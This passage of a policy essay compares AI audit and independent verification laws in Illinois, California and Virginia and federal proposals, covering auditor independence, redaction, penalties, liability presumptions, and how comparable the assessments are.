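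The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to please the developer. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free usage credits, like those OpenAI gave METR, would count. Auditors must show competence and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but no state body approves them beforehand.

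Auditors have a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The audit provisions do not mention interviews with staff or experiments on models. An auditor who wanted either would have to argue that the right to "materials" covers it, or persuade the developer to allow it.

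The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These should cover how the auditor worked, the kinds of information it reviewed, who took part, their conflicts of interest and where the developer departed from its duties. The developer can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. Brundage and colleagues instead propose giving some regulators the full report. The Act does not require the auditor to confirm that the redactions leave the conclusions intact, which METR did for OpenAI.

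According to Levi and colleagues, a developer that fails to arrange the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest companies covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit would also cost roughly $1 million, so the first penalty may be no more expensive than such an audit. Most developers will probably comply anyway to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit, and the bigger risk is that they will buy the lightest audit the Act allows.

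### California will approve the assessors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a status, independent verification organisation (IVO), for private assessors that the state recognises as expert. AB 1405 creates a registry for AI auditors in general.

The signed text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what applicants must submit, how it will judge them, and when it will suspend or remove them. The law sets no deadline for approving the first IVO. An IVO can charge the companies it assesses a market rate, but it must remain free of their control and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result.

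The law explicitly allows anyone to develop, sell or run an AI system in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. The booking vendor might hire an IVO to impress hospitals, but a vendor that expects to fail can choose not to.

An earlier version of the bill would have done more to make assessments comparable. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member commission that would have written two kinds of shared standard, one for compliance with state law and one for identifying systems that substantially exceeded its requirements. Fathom sponsored the bill and AI safety groups supported it, while technology trade associations opposed it. The signed law includes neither the commission nor the shared standards. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so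 two approved IVOs could test booking agents on entirely different calls.

The agency could still reduce these differences through its approval criteria. The law requires it to align those criteria with existing audit standards, where practicable, to promote consistency and comparability. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. As at Appia, those engineers have a reason to prefer tests their own products would pass.

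Every year, an IVO must tell the agency and the legislature about its methods and any changes in its funding or governance that are relevant to its independence. It does not have to report the results for the companies it assessed. A hospital could therefore learn how an IVO works without learning which vendors failed or how many did.

AB 1405 applies more widely. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), its registry of auditors must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a firm that only measures how often an AI booking agent books appointments correctly might not have to register.

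Registered auditors must show their registration number in advertisements and give each client a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules because a state board already regulates them.

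The limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients became weaker as the bill progressed. One draft would have barred an auditor from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the signed law mentions a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only while the auditor is taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore seek a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, unless the law's general rule on conflicts of interest prevents it.

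Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told CIO Dive that the two laws are a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". That seems fair, because California is preparing a supply of assessors but does not yet require audits, while Illinois requires audits but has not decided who is qualified to do them.

### A study in Virginia and proposals in Washington

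Virginia has not yet decided whether to create a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* instructs a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible, including what risks AI poses in the state, whether those risks can be measured, and what the framework would cost. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026. If it recommends a framework, it must also consider whether the state could license IVOs and which agency should do so.

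Virginia's study concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. That would include harm from a missed heart attack, which the Illinois framework does not cover. In its late-October article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expected legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study went as planned.

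The most detailed proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June as a discussion draft with no legal force. It includes a part on transparency and independent verification. Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?* (2026), a software vendor's article, says the draft would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year by state-licensed IVOs. Illinois requires one audit a year. But if each state set its own licensing conditions, developers might choose an IVO licensed by the least demanding state.

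Both leading developers that have taken a public position support outside assessment. OpenAI told California that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments but called the state's laws a step in the right direction. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI also backs the similar frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard.

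Anthropic has become more insistent on testing. According to the California committee's analysis, it argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew what standards a testing regime should use and that the way to learn was to build prototypes. By June 2026, Dario Amodei was calling for compulsory testing of powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other risks worse. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

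Anthropic's accompanying proposal would fill some gaps in the Illinois law. An evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models, could ask questions, and would publish a review that also assessed whether the redactions were appropriate. Large developers have a commercial reason to favour national rules, because they would bind rivals and replace differing state laws. That does not make the proposal weak, but it is a reason for smaller companies and the public to help draft the details.

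Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers. But on 29 September the White House released an accord that calls on developers to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited assessments and audits for AIUC-1, so it would profit from stricter requirements, but hospitals and regulators would also need those definitions before they could rely on the results.

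A federal requirement could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois Act lets developers comply by following a designated federal law or guidance document, but only if its audit requirements are substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter. The accord's general promise of outside assessment would probably not meet that standard. Congress might still override the state law, which would leave the public worse off if the national requirement were weaker.

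### Should an audit protect a company in court?

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) should be compulsory for catastrophic risks but voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage. Fathom would use "market advantage, legal clarity, and access to insurance" to encourage companies to volunteer.

An early draft of SB 813 offered a strong form of legal clarity. If a system injured someone while it was certified, its developer would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If the booking agent missed a heart attack, the patient's family would have had to rebut that presumption, perhaps by paying experts to show what the certifier had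 missed.

The savings from such protection could cover the cost of a serious assessment. Suppose a vendor expects lawsuits to cost it an average of $200,000 a year, and the presumption would halve that. The certificate would save $100,000 a year, before counting any extra sales. A vendor that had avoided outside scrutiny might then decide an assessment was worth the expense, and the assessor might find faults that would otherwise have hurt patients.

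But a lenient certificate would save just as much. The lenient certifier described earlier passes 24 of every 40 failing agents. The presumption would make it harder for patients to sue over those 24, and it would give vendors with failing agents another reason to choose the lenient certifier. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The presumption would also weaken liability insurers' reason to demand precautions.

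The signed law is a compromise. An audit under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The vendor can tell the court about the audit, and the family can reply that the auditor tested only English calls. The wording does not require a favourable result, so a vendor might try to gain credit for an audit that found serious faults, although it would then have to explain why it had not fixed them.

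This gives companies less certainty than the presumption, so fewer may volunteer. It is still the more sensible rule while nobody knows how often California's future IVOs will pass unsafe systems. The state could measure this by sending them systems with known faults. If an IVO caught nearly all of those faults, the case for stronger protection would be better, limited to the version and risks the IVO had examined.

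### Which harms the laws miss

CDT also warns that assessment schemes can miss the most important ways AI creates risk, or neglect the harms that most affect people. The American laws cover these subjects unevenly.

The Illinois Act addresses rare disasters through a framework that covers stolen model weights and models that evade human control. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The Act counts an event as a catastrophe only if it meets two conditions. A single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A booking agent that missed heart attacks would not meet the second condition, however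 many patients died.

New York City's law deals with an everyday harm, the loss of a job opportunity. CDT thinks the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and the low number of published audits supports this view. California's IVOs could examine almost any AI system, including the booking agent, but only if a company wants them to.

Lawmakers had some reason to be cautious about prescribing tests. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very difficult to build, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. But disclosure rules do not depend on a perfect test, so these problems do not explain why Illinois lets developers describe their thresholds in different terms, or why California lets IVOs keep their clients' results private.

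### Comparing an Illinois audit with a Californian verification

If one developer underwent an Illinois audit and its rival hired a Californian independent verification organization (IVO), the two assessments would meet few of the conditions for a fair comparison.

| Condition | Illinois audit | Californian IVO's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer's compliance and internal controls | Varies with the engagement |
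| Criteria | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | Not fixed by law; the agency will consider existing standards |
| Method | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | Methods the IVO proposes when it applies |
| Pass mark | Substantial compliance | None in the law |
| Competence | The auditor must show it, but no state body approves auditors | The state approves each IVO |
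| Reporting | Public summary and redacted report | No duty to publish the results |

The Illinois auditor might report that the first developer substantially followed its framework, and the IVO that the second developer's model refused 97% of requests for help with weapons. A hospital or insurer could not use these findings to decide which developer was safer, because the audit covers a company's conduct and the test covers a model's behaviour. It would learn more if both developers had both assessments, but the results still might not be comparable, since IVOs could use different requests and Illinois audits could rest on different thresholds.

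The laws allow closer alignment between the assessments. An Illinois developer could choose a Californian IVO as its auditor, which would add a state check on the auditor's competence. SB 813 also directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere if they meet its own. However, California's approval criteria are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may have to start without them.

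California could publish its criteria earlier and require IVOs to use the report headings that Illinois already requires. It could also ask each IVO to state the model version, test conditions, pass marks and number of systems it had failed. Illinois developers could voluntarily ask their auditors for the same details. These steps wouldn't require the two states to agree on a single safety test, but they would have to happen before assessors developed different practices.
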